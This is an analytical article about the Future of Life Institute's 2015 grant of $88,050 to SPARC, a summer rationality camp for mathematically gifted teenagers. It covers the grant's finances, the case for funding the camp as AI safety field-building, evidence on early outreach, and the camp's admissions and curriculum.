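# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 Grant to SPARC, a Summer Program for Mathematically Talented High-School Students

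## The grant, the funding round and SPARC's finances

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit based in Boston, recommended a grant of $88,050 for SPARC, a summer program for high-school students. The grant was part of FLI's first funding round in AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including severe harm from very capable ones. Most of the money in the round went to research. Volunteers ran FLI, which was then about a year old, and Max Tegmark of MIT was its president.

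SPARC stands for Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (some sources write "on" or "for" instead of "in"). Applied rationality means using findings on probability, decisions and cognitive bias in everyday choices. The program, which is free, first ran in August 2012 and brings together roughly 30 to 35 mathematically gifted teenagers for about two weeks each summer. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, names five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Steinhardt, the investigator on the FLI grant, was a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Stanford and led SPARC's fundraising from companies.

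SPARC was not a separate legal entity in those years. Its fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR, a registered charity, received and administered money for SPARC, which had no charitable status. Salamon was CFAR's executive director. CFAR spent $920,414 in 2015, according to the tax return in Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality*, and SPARC accounted for about a tenth of that.

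### The 2015 round

The round grew out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and an open letter published that month, in which AI researchers called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first competition and kept $4 million for later.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small groups, and center grants of up to $1.5 million for new institutes working on AI policy. Eligible fields included computer science, law, ethics, economics, and "education and outreach". FLI's examples of education and outreach were summer or winter schools for AI graduate students and postdocs, and short courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. The examples did not include programs for high-school students, but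 any project aimed at making AI more robust or beneficial could apply, even if its topic was not listed. FLI expected, "very roughly", to spend 15% of the money on education.

Proposals had to be topical and promise a large positive impact per dollar. Topical proposals aimed to make AI safer or more useful to society, not simply more capable, and priority went to work that would still matter if AI far exceeded its present abilities. To judge impact per dollar, reviewers weighed scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, the team's qualifications, the grant's role in someone's career, and cost. Short initial proposals were due on March 1. FLI's panel invited the better applicants to submit full proposals by May 17, outside experts reviewed those in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards.

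Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed the competition closely because it was considering adding money. Its program officer Howie Lempel read first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisors, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals this funded would otherwise have won money from the round. It did not say which proposals those were, so it is unclear whether SPARC was among them.

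FLI told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy criticized this advice because it pushed budgets down and may have driven some strong applicants away. SPARC's request was under $100,000, but it is unknown whether Steinhardt lowered it because of the advice.

Nearly 300 applicants had entered, and 37 won. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the total as "about $7 million", while its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Neither page explains the difference, but it is probably between a plan and a result, since FLI said in July that it planned to award the higher amount and later said that it had awarded the lower one. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to just under $7.2 million, which matches the July plan.

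A condition on Musk's gift may account for some of the gap. FLI had to pay out his money evenly, $2 million in each of three years. If it funded one-year or two-year projects, it could not easily use the money left in the later years, and Open Philanthropy judged it "essentially impossible" for FLI to spend the whole budget if it funded even a few of them. Open Philanthropy eased the problem by contributing money and by suggesting to some applicants that they extend their projects, which many agreed to do.

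The published amounts are "recommended" amounts because FLI advised a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund made the grants. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes.

### SPARC's share

FLI listed SPARC's award under "conference and education", a category with four entries.

| Investigator | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
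| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Expert workshops on the control of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Anna Salamon, CFAR | Rationality training for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | SPARC | $88,050 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A one-day summit on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |

The four grants total $448,807. SPARC's share is about a fifth of that and between 1.2% and 1.4% of the round, depending on the total used. The whole category received 6% or 7% of the money, well below the 15% that FLI had tentatively planned for education alone. Two of the four projects were meetings of experts. Only Salamon's and Steinhardt's aimed to teach students, and together they received just under $200,000, or about 3% of the round.

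Both of those grants also went to founders of SPARC, and a third founder, Christiano, won a research grant in the same round for work on keeping AI systems under human control, so FLI funded the same small group several times.

### What the money paid for

SPARC's organizers reported their spending in a document for Open Philanthropy, SPARC (2016). The 2015 program cost $90,942.02. More than half of that, $53,014, paid for lodging and classrooms during the camp and for a three-day workshop where instructors prepared. CFAR staff who taught at the camp cost $12,000, travel for instructors and for students in financial need cost just under $12,000, and food cost $10,832. Supplies, printing, a rental car and miscellaneous items made up the remaining $3,100 or so. Instructors from outside CFAR worked without pay. The organizers had expected to spend $79,350, and CFAR covered the overrun of $11,592.

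According to the same document, FLI was covering $29,350 for 2016. That is exactly one third of $88,050, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016). *Center for Applied Rationality* describes a three-year FLI grant paying about $30,000 in both 2016 and 2017. Each installment would have covered 32% of SPARC's 2015 costs, so all three together would have fallen slightly short of them. With 30 to 35 students at the camp, each installment comes to between $840 and $980 per student.

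FLI's three installments helped pay for SPARC in the summers of 2016 and 2017, and in either 2015 or 2018. The grant did not fund SPARC's first three camps, in 2012, 2013 and 2014, which took place before the funding round existed.

The dates make 2018 the more likely final year of FLI support. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, SPARC 2015 ran from August 4 to August 16. FLI's call gave September 1 as the start date for funded projects, and Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, expected most research projects to start by September. Rice and Naik also date the payment of Salamon's grant to September 1. If SPARC's money moved on the same schedule, it arrived about two weeks after the 2015 camp ended, and three yearly payments from that date could have supported the camps of 2016, 2017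 and 2018. Open Philanthropy mentions only 2016 and 2017, but this does not rule out FLI support in 2018, since Open Philanthropy's own grant covered only those two years.

The accounts, however, favor 2015. SPARC's expected costs for that year, $79,350, exactly equal $50,000 plus one FLI installment. The organizers blacked out the names and amounts of their 2015 sponsors, so nobody can check whether FLI was among them, but the match would be a strange coincidence if FLI's first installment wasn't in that year's budget. FLI could have paid for the camp after it ended. On balance, 2015 seems somewhat more likely than 2018.

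Even so, FLI probably deserves little credit for bringing the 2015 students to SPARC. It announced its recommendations on July 1, five weeks before the camp opened, and the organizers must have made most of their arrangements by then. A payment for that summer would mostly have reduced the amount that CFAR or some other sponsor had to pay. The organizers could, however, plan the 2016 and 2017 camps knowing they had FLI's money.

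FLI's page for the grant also lists a machine-learning paper that Steinhardt wrote with Percy Liang and presented at the NIPS conference in 2016. Steinhardt and Liang showed that researchers can use unlabeled data alone to estimate how often a deployed model makes mistakes, even if that data looks quite unlike the data the model learned from. This works if the data splits into three parts that are independent of one another once the true label is known.

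Nothing shows that the SPARC grant paid for this work. FLI lists the paper under "Publications" without saying who funded it, and the project summary on the same page describes a summer program and no research. If all three installments went toward the costs of the camp, as the 2016 one did, none of the $88,050 was left for the paper. Open Philanthropy also reported that Steinhardt took no pay for his work on SPARC. The listing is better read as a record of a grantee's publication than as a sign that the grant funded it.

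### Funding after 2015

FLI was SPARC's largest identifiable funder for less than a year. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended giving SPARC $304,000 over two years, with $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017.

The organizers had asked for help with a projected 2016 budget of $167,000, which was $76,000 more than they had spent the year before. Of the increase, $47,500 would pay half the cost of a full-time employee to handle logistics. Another $10,000 would go to events for alumni and $10,000 to a contingency reserve, with smaller sums for student travel, equipment and staff time. SPARC had no reserve fund and no full-time staff. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to free people such as Steinhardt and Christiano from logistics. It also hoped that the camp would lead more very able students to take an interest in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the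 ways of doing the most good. Its main concern was that CFAR would employ and manage the new logistics worker, because it had "some reservations about CFAR's management capabilities". It nonetheless gave CFAR a separate grant of $1,035,000 two months later.

The organizers had asked Open Philanthropy to pay their projected 2016 costs minus FLI's $29,350 installment, or $137,650, and it gave very nearly that amount. FLI's installment was therefore needed to meet that year's budget, though it now covered less than a fifth of projected costs. For 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $167,000, the full projected cost for 2016, without deducting FLI's installment. Unless costs rose again, that grant covered the whole camp, and FLI's 2017 installment would have gone to reserves or extras.

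Open Philanthropy kept supporting SPARC for another eight years. In early 2018 it renewed its support with $560,000 over two years, citing much the same hopes as before. In August 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022), it recommended $700,000 over two more years. By then its stated interest included longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. These sums average $280,000 and $350,000 a year, far more than the camp cost in 2015. Rice and Naik describe the 2018 grant as money for SPARC "and related activities", which may explain part of the growth.

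The last grant, in August 2024, was for $180,000. Good Ventures' *SPARC* (2024) calls it an "exit grant", a final payment to keep a grantee running while it looks for other funders. Open Philanthropy's four grants total $1,744,000, almost twenty times what FLI gave.

The exit grant went directly to SPARC, whereas the earlier grants had gone to CFAR. SPARC's organizers had incorporated their own nonprofit that July, and they obtained tax-exempt status for it before the end of the year. Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality* reproduces the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which shows revenue of $180,000, the same amount as the exit grant, and no spending. Zhang is the nonprofit's president, and none of its three officers drew a salary.

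In a 2026 appeal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, SPARC's organizers put the cost of the camp at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students over some 11 days, or around $450 per student per day at the upper end. That is not far above the 2015 bill, and below the budget they had drawn up for 2016. They reported $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, enough to cover the low end of the cost range and most of the high end. They preferred not to have those firms as their only sponsors, and they were asking for money to support students' own projects during and after the camp.

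## Why an AI safety fund paid for a high-school program

Open Philanthropy saw FLI's 2015 round mainly as a way to build up AI safety as a field, and education is part of building a field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early review of AI risk as a cause for philanthropists, includes education among the things they could fund, but specifically education related to research on AI's safety, ethics, law and economics. A camp for teenagers is not closely related to such research, so SPARC's organizers had to explain how the camp might lead to it.

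### The argument

The organizers based their proposal, which Kumar reproduces, on the idea that AI's impact on society depends on the "sociological state" of AI research (who does it and how they think) as well as its technical state. They wanted the next generation of AI researchers to be thoughtful, intelligent and safety-conscious, so they proposed a summer program for "extraordinarily gifted" high-school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The program would emphasize AI, how to correct cognitive biases, and how to choose a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".

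Christiano made a shorter version of the case in slides that FLI hosts on its website. The slides are undated, but they almost certainly come from a talk on January 5, 2017, at a workshop for FLI's grantees. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Christiano and Salamon that afternoon under "Grant-winner talks on education". A panel on educating and mentoring AI safety researchers followed, moderated by Critch. The workshop took place at Asilomar, in California (Krakovna, 2017, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*). However, the slides give Christiano's affiliation as UC Berkeley, while the schedule gives OpenAI.

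According to the January 2017 slides, SPARC had added explicit discussion of the impacts and ethics of AI "this year." That probably meant the 2016 camp, the first that the organizers could plan after receiving FLI's money. The proposal had promised two classes on AI's effects on society, so FLI may have paid for a change in the curriculum as well as part of the lodging bill.

Christiano wrote that SPARC could identify high-school students with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers", and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. The students were already very good at quantitative thinking, and to make them more thoughtful, instructors encouraged them to think just as rigorously about a much broader range of topics. Christiano suggested that this might give many of them a head start of several years.

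The case for the grant rests on four claims: that AI's effects depend partly on who builds it, that SPARC could find future leading researchers in high school, that two weeks at the program could change how they think or what they work on, and that more thoughtful researchers make AI safer. The first claim is the easiest to accept, since researchers choose which problems to study and which dangers to take seriously. But employers, investors and governments limit those choices, and neither the proposal nor the slides address how much a researcher's character matters under those pressures.

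### Finding future researchers in high school

There is good evidence that contest results predict research success, although most of it appeared after the grant. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) compared a database of 37,244 participants in five international science Olympiads with a list of about 2,100 people who won major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. Olympiad participants made up 5% of the winners, and IMO participants won almost 13% of the mathematics prizes. About one in 56 IMO gold medalists had won a major prize, roughly 75 times the rate among graduates of ten leading universities. In an updated version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) reported that three in 100 gold medalists had won a major prize, and that the medalists had won 10% of the most prestigious prizes.

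Even at the higher rate, a camp of 30 IMO gold medalists would include only about one future winner of a major prize, and many SPARC students had weaker records. But a major prize is a very high bar. Of the top 100 scorers in each of the five Olympiads in 2000, 58% went on to earn doctorates. Christiano's "significant probability" is fair as a description of the chance of a serious research career, but generous for the chance of reaching the very top of a field.

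Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They reviewed data on more than 34,000 world-class adults in science, music, sports and chess, and found that the top performers in youth and the top performers in adulthood are mostly different people. In chess, for example, the world's top ten players under 14 and the top ten adults are nearly 90% different people over time.

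The two findings are compatible. If Olympiad medalists win 10% of the top prizes, other people win 90%, so a camp that recruits from mathematics contests can gather students with unusually good prospects and still miss most of the people who will lead the field. That limits how far SPARC could shape "the next generation of AI researchers", but it doesn't make its students a poor choice.

Güllich and colleagues also found that world-class adults had practiced a wider range of disciplines in their youth than peers who peaked just below that level. This is mildly encouraging for a camp where mathematics students spend part of the day on other subjects, but the finding concerns years of practice, and Christiano's slides describe a 12-day program.

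### What two weeks could change

Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found in *Invisible Geniuses* that International Mathematical Olympiad participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications than equally talented participants from rich countries. What talented students go on to do evidently depends a great deal on their circumstances after the contest, so a program could make a difference.

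*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* describes a randomized trial of high-school summer programs at an elite technical institution. Students offered a place were more likely to graduate from elite colleges and to earn degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. According to J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, the students entered the trial in 2014, 2015 and 2016, in the summer before their final year of high school.

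SPARC's students had less to gain of this kind, because most were already headed for strong universities and technical degrees. Its organizers promised to change students' judgment and priorities, which a degree does not measure. The trial makes it more believable that a summer in high school can affect someone's path years later, but it provides no direct evidence that a camp can make a future AI researcher more careful.

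It is also unclear how hard SPARC tried to influence careers. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), an interview with SPARC's director, Zhang, reported that instructors taught the core ideas of EA and exposed students to AI safety, but did not push them toward either. "We expose them to good ideas," Zhang said, and called this a healthier way to mentor. The "official SPARC stance" was to make students future leaders in their communities, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law".

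This can be consistent with the proposal, since a teacher can present AI safety research as a leading option without pressing anyone to choose it, but the emphasis is very different. The organizers were writing to a fund that paid for AI safety work, and they named one career. Zhang, speaking to a general audience three years later, named four fields, three of them outside AI. Davey mentions that SPARC inspired a European program, ESPR, "explicitly focused on AI risk", which suggests SPARC itself had a broader purpose.

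Open Philanthropy's hopes fell somewhere in between. In *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), it hoped that students would become more aware of both EA and the risks from advanced AI. Zhang's approach could make them more aware. Open Philanthropy said it could not easily judge the camp's impact so far, because the program was young and its students were still in high school. It relied instead on its high opinion of several instructors, the students' evident talent, and conversations with people who knew the camp.

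### Is sixteen too early?

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. The survey was invitation-only, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisors knew and expected to do a great deal of good. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, reported that respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20, and that 9% had heard of them at 16 or younger. Respondents were also asked what age would have been best for them personally to first hear of these ideas, and the average answer was about 16.

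The answers give some support for reaching people in high school, since many respondents thought they would have been ready for the ideas years before they encountered them. But people who became committed at 20 may misremember how receptive they were at 16. Rose also described the results as "primarily data about success stories", and the survey captured very little about people who had moved toward this work and then turned away, or who had never started. The 9% figure also doesn't give a success rate for early contact, because nobody knows how many other teenagers heard the same ideas and lost interest.

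Open Philanthropy published no result for SPARC. The survey also came too early to judge the camps that FLI helped fund, because it tended to miss people who had entered the field very recently. A student who attended at 17 in 2016 was about 21 when the survey went out, and probably still at university. The survey therefore helps in deciding whether 16 is too young to hear about AI risk, but not whether SPARC changed anyone's career.

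In the same months, effective altruists were publicly debating outreach to high-school students. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) thought they had become too pessimistic about it after several disappointing attempts. Those attempts had been short and had selected students for little besides their age, whereas SPARC and ESPR selected for talent and spent much longer with each student. Shlegeris knew "a decent number" of their alumni who had gone on to work on problems that effective altruists consider most important, but conceded that the camps' effect was hard to establish.

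Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, replied in the comments on the post with figures from a much larger survey of the EA community. The most engaged respondents had first encountered EA at a median age of 22. David Moss, who had analyzed the data, added that engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20, and that those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. By this measure, 17 is not too early to get involved, but it has no advantage over college age.

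### The long wait for results

Teenage recruits will take longer to start doing good. Shlegeris suggested a way to account for the delay: if each year of waiting reduces the value of a person's work by 10%, someone recruited at the start of high school is worth about 66% as much as someone recruited at the start of college, four years later. High-school outreach would then need to cost about 35% less per recruit to compete.

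The delay was a bigger drawback for FLI, because its other grantees could start research within months, while a SPARC student who went through college and a doctorate might need ten years. At the same 10% rate, work that starts in ten years is worth about 35% as much as the same work today, and less if AI safety research is especially urgent in the meantime.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives examples of faster field-building. Within a year and a half, FLI's grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy singled out a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a major machine-learning conference in 2016 as good for the field. It considered the grants to SPARC and CFAR "likely to be valuable", but it cited no new results and referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the reasons.

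SPARC was at least cheap to fund. Many of the round's three-year projects cost around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect to pay for a single graduate student. FLI paid SPARC about half that much per year, so one additional safety researcher every few years might have justified the grant.

Students can also lose interest during the wait. Peter Hurford, who had thought about an earlier high-school outreach project, warned in the comments on Shlegeris's post that four years of college give people plenty of time to change what they care about. In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey made the same objection to outreach to anyone under 20, though he admitted that he would have gained a lot from hearing about EA earlier. Todd pointed out that college students can soon take relevant jobs, while high-school students first have to find a new group at university.

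Hurford also gave the best reply, that students who hear these ideas before college can choose their subjects and internships accordingly. Todd doubted that this would help much, since the usual advice to attend a good university and study something quantitative is sound and widely known. Some students seem to stay involved. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, described a growing group who had attended EA-adjacent camps in high school and then joined EA clubs in college. It gave no figure for those who dropped out.

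### Developers instead of safety researchers

A camp that interests gifted students in AI may lead them to build AI rather than make it safe. Olympiad participants are likely to become builders. Agarwal and colleagues note that three of them, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, were on OpenAI's founding team. Zhang told Davey that SPARC wanted to make its students "more powerful individuals who can bring positive change to the world". If students gain that power without a concern for safety, the camp speeds up AI development, whereas FLI's call for proposals had asked for work that did more than make AI more capable.

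According to the proposal, SPARC's organizers wanted the whole AI community to consist of careful, broad-minded people, so a developer who takes safety seriously would count as a success. The case for the grant therefore depends heavily on the claim that thoughtful researchers make AI safer, but neither the proposal nor the slides provide evidence for it. A thoughtful researcher might refuse to build a dangerous system, but another might join the team building it, hoping to influence the project from inside, and end up mostly helping it go faster.

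An evaluator could also easily mistake an ordinary AI career for a success. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about projects that addressed safety in name only, with researchers doing work they would have done anyway. Similarly, an alumnus who was always going to work in AI might now describe the job in terms of safety.

### Presenting a cause to minors

Joey also objected that outreach to people under 20 felt like "targeting the young/naive". A commenter on Shlegeris's post who had attended ESPR at 17 shared the worry, because high-school students are impressionable, especially around people they respect. The commenter had found the camp "incredibly positive" but knew others who had not, mostly because of its rationality content. Hurford noted that good students often want to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. If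 so, instructors could easily overestimate their influence.

Someone else replied that teenagers absorb values from somewhere anyway, so effective altruists might as well share theirs with care. Two others disagreed. One thought that effective altruism demands more of a person's life than most sets of values do, and the other thought that few teenagers are otherwise influenced so strongly and deliberately.

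Another commenter raised the students' safety. ESPR had allowed a man who was later credibly accused of serious abuse to assist at the camp. CFAR, which helped run ESPR, called its decision "particularly unwise" and said it did not believe any students had been harmed. The episode did not involve SPARC, but CFAR was also SPARC's fiscal sponsor.

Zhang's policy of exposing students to ideas without pushing them answers much of the ethical objection, if instructors follow it in conversation as well as in class. But it also weakens the organizers' case to FLI, because with less steering from instructors, the grant relied more on students choosing AI safety for themselves.

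## How SPARC chose and taught its students

SPARC's instructors did not push students toward AI safety, so the camp's effect on the field depended on who came and what they encountered there. The organizers changed both between 2012 and 2026.

### Admissions

SPARC began as a camp for contest winners. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch described its students as having top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that many SPARC students had scored highly among US participants in national or international contests.

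The organizers relied heavily on contest results to screen applicants. One organizer, an IMO medalist, gave two reasons. First, contests produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign of ability available before someone starts a research career. Second, contest students form a community that the instructors understood and had credibility with, and that the organizer thought could benefit from learning something like rationality. The organizer conceded that contests don't find a very large share of people with comparable ability, which fits the later evidence on prizewinners.

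The second reason may have mattered as much as the first. Instructors who hope to change how teenagers think need their respect, and Critch says that Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang had all competed in the IMO. A camp run by people with no background in math contests would probably have had less effect, though critics of outreach to minors worry about this kind of influence.

Evan Chen, in *Things SPARC*, told prospective applicants for the 2016 camp that tuition, room and board were free and that they needed no recommendation letters. The age range was wide at first. According to an announcement cited in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the 2012 camp was open to all high-school students, including those about to start high school and those who had just finished.

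Zhang told Davey that by 2018 the organizers had experimented with admitting excellent writers and "original thinkers", who brought something the Olympiad students lacked. Zhang considered these students a consistent success, but gave no figures for how many there were or how they fared. Admitting them made sense for a camp meant to produce leaders in many fields. The benefit to FLI was less obvious, since a gifted writer is less likely than a gifted mathematician to become a technical AI researcher, though AI policy also needs people who write well.

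Today students apply in writing, and the organizers hold a short interview if they need one, according to Borderless, a website that lists opportunities for students. Applicants don't have to submit grades, test scores or recommendation letters. The organizers look for people who are curious, self-reflective or good at simplifying hard problems, and they invite applicants to describe projects and awards they are proud of. Applicants can live anywhere. The organizers generally choose students in at least 11th grade but also consider undergraduates who haven't finished their first year.

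Contest students still attend, but they seem to make up a smaller share of the group. Davey wrote in 2018 that most students had won mathematics and computing Olympiads. In 2026, three of the roughly 30 students had competed at the IMO, the organizers wrote on Manifund. Davey was probably counting national contests too, so the change may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

### Schedule and teachers

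The first camp lasted a week, from August 6 to 13, 2012, at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2013 the camp usually ran for about 12 days. Christiano's slides from January 2017 list 30 students, 12 days and 30 hours of class, along with labs, other activities and "lots of discussion".

SPARC's 30 hours of classes over 12 days averaged only two and a half hours a day. The founders thought that conversations after class often had more impact than the classes themselves, so they set aside time for group discussions and one-on-one talks. In 2017 they made half of all classes optional, at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. Davey said the classes were still full. Students at ESPR, SPARC's European counterpart, also tend to say that the classes weren't the point, and often mention the other participants and the atmosphere instead.

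A list of classes is therefore a rough guide to what any one student learned. In 2017, one student might have skipped some of the teaching on AI, if it was in the optional half, while another might have spent several evenings discussing AI risk with an instructor.

Most of the instructors were young researchers who worked without pay. In 2013 Christiano, Steinhardt and Zhang were doctoral students, as was another instructor, Nisan Stiennon, who studied mathematics at Stanford. By 2016 Zhang was a visiting assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, and Critch was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Christiano managed the program while finishing a doctorate in computer science. CFAR paid Salamon, but Open Philanthropy reported that she spent only slightly more time on SPARC than the volunteers did.

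Few researchers worked on AI safety in 2016, but students at SPARC could spend almost two weeks with three of them and ask about their work. Such close contact is hard to arrange in an ordinary summer school.

Guest speakers came from universities, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Dropbox and Quora. Albert Ni, an engineer at Dropbox, spoke about common mistakes that "math people" make when they try to do other things later in life.

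### What the early camps taught

Critch set out three aims for the 2013 curriculum, and instructors had pursued the same aims in 2012. Students would learn mathematical tools for thinking about large-scale questions, such as how to judge a public policy or compare charities. They would learn to notice cognitive biases (common errors of judgment) in their own decisions and other people's, including decisions about careers. They would also practice work habits and social skills so they could join teams working on important problems.

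AI was only a small part of this plan. Critch listed basic machine-learning methods among the mathematical tools but did not mention AI safety or AI's effects on society. But the camp already encouraged students to think about important problems and useful careers, so instructors could add AI safety later without changing the camp's basic purpose.

Zhang taught classes on social skills and on signaling (how people's behavior conveys information about them), and sometimes led improvisational games. Zhang justified the social-skills classes by asking what one additional piece of knowledge would help each student most. For students who already excel at mathematics, the answer is usually not more mathematics. Many of them find it hard to argue productively or get along with people, and they need both skills to put their ideas into practice.

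Other classes covered everyday habits. Chen remembered one on good posture and another on "aversion factoring", in which students work out why they avoid something, such as exercise, and try to fix the cause. In a class on expanding comfort zones, Chen learned to climb trees.

Instructors also taught cognitive biases in class, but Zhang thought the camp's culture mattered more. Staff and students pointed out biases to one another in ordinary conversation. One such bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

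### An exercise in probability

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, has been part of the curriculum since at least Chen's time. ESPR's class on it uses medical tests as an example. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 10% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

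Someone who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess about 90%. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. Because the disease is so rare, only 9 of the 108 positive results come from people who are ill.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds that the person is ill are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A second positive result multiplies them by nine again, giving 9 to 11, a 45% probability of illness. This assumes that errors in the two tests are independent. If the same harmless condition triggers both, the second result adds much less evidence.

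SPARC's *Student life* describes a class on "superforecasting" that combines Bayes' rule with calibration. People are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Chen listed calibration among the skills learned at the camp, and mentioned being able to tell 90% confidence from 70%.

Students can check their calibration by writing down predictions, giving each a probability, and later counting how many came true. Suppose a student makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence. About 18 should come true. If only 14 do, the student was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

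Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A student who says 70% for predictions that come true 70% of the time gets an average score of 0.21. An overconfident student who says 90% for the same predictions averages 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to every question.

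SPARC also holds a "Fermithon", a contest in making rough estimates of unknown quantities. The organizers use it to improve students' calibration.

### What one student took away

Chen attended SPARC as a student in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a junior counselor in 2015. He later credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used, and attributed the rest to mathematics contests and living in college dormitories. He also said that many students who had attended both SPARC and MOP, the training camp for the US Olympiad team, felt they had learned more at SPARC.

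Chen described at length a habit of examining his own life. He dropped classes and activities that added little, became more willing to spend money to save time, and found it fun to think about how to be more productive. He used expected value, which weighs each possible result by its probability, to decide what to try. By that measure, a new activity is often worth trying if it requires a small, fixed investment and could bring a large benefit. He also grew more willing to take unconventional paths, such as "essentially dropping out of high school" to train for the IMO.

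Chen thought people underestimated the value of the other students. He found it very hard to be reflective on his own, and the camp introduced him to a group who enjoyed thinking about how to live well. Some lessons didn't last, including many of the social skills, and he believed students mostly kept what mattered to them.

Chen's list includes neither AI nor choosing a career for the good it could do. This is weak evidence about the curriculum, since it is one person's list and he said he had probably forgotten some things. But it fits Critch's plan for 2013, in which AI was a minor topic. Chen's time as a student ended before FLI made its grant, so his account shows what the camp could do for a student without FLI's help. He came back twice, so he was probably more enthusiastic than most.

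In March 2018 Chen added a warning that the description now seemed much less accurate. He wrote that his own views and values had changed and that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, but he did not say how.

### The AI classes of 2016 and 2017

Part of the change was probably more teaching about AI. According to Davey, instructors held more than 10 classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) over the 2016 and 2017 camps. Davey named six:

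| Teacher | Classes |
|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow" |
| Paul Christiano | "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding" |
| John Schulman | "Optimization" |
| Michael Webb | "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization" |

In its proposal to FLI, SPARC had promised "many" classes on AI and related technical subjects, including two about AI's effects on society. Steinhardt's two classes and Schulman's were technical. TensorFlow is Google's software for building machine-learning models, and optimization is the mathematics used to train them. Webb's class clearly dealt with AI's effects on society, and "Irresponsible Futurism" probably did too. "Effective Do-Gooding" sounds more like a class on effective altruism.

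The organizers seem to have kept their promise if they meant two classes in total. They may also have kept it if they meant two each summer, but we can't tell from the titles alone because Davey left several classes unnamed. Christiano's January 2017 slides also suggest that the organizers kept their promise.

The promised "emphasis" on AI is less evident. SPARC held more than 10 classes on AI over two summers, or about five a summer. If each lasted an hour, they took up about a sixth of each summer's 30 hours of class, or slightly more. AI was a substantial subject, but most of the teaching was about other things.

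The new classes also needed little extra money. Steinhardt and Christiano were already volunteer instructors, and both worked on AI. FLI's grant may have prompted them to teach more about AI, but they could have done so without it, and rising interest in the field might have led them to do it anyway.

### The camp in 2026

The 2026 camp ran from July 22 to August 1 at California State University, East Bay, with about 30 students. At 11 days, it was slightly shorter than most of the camps between 2013 and 2018.

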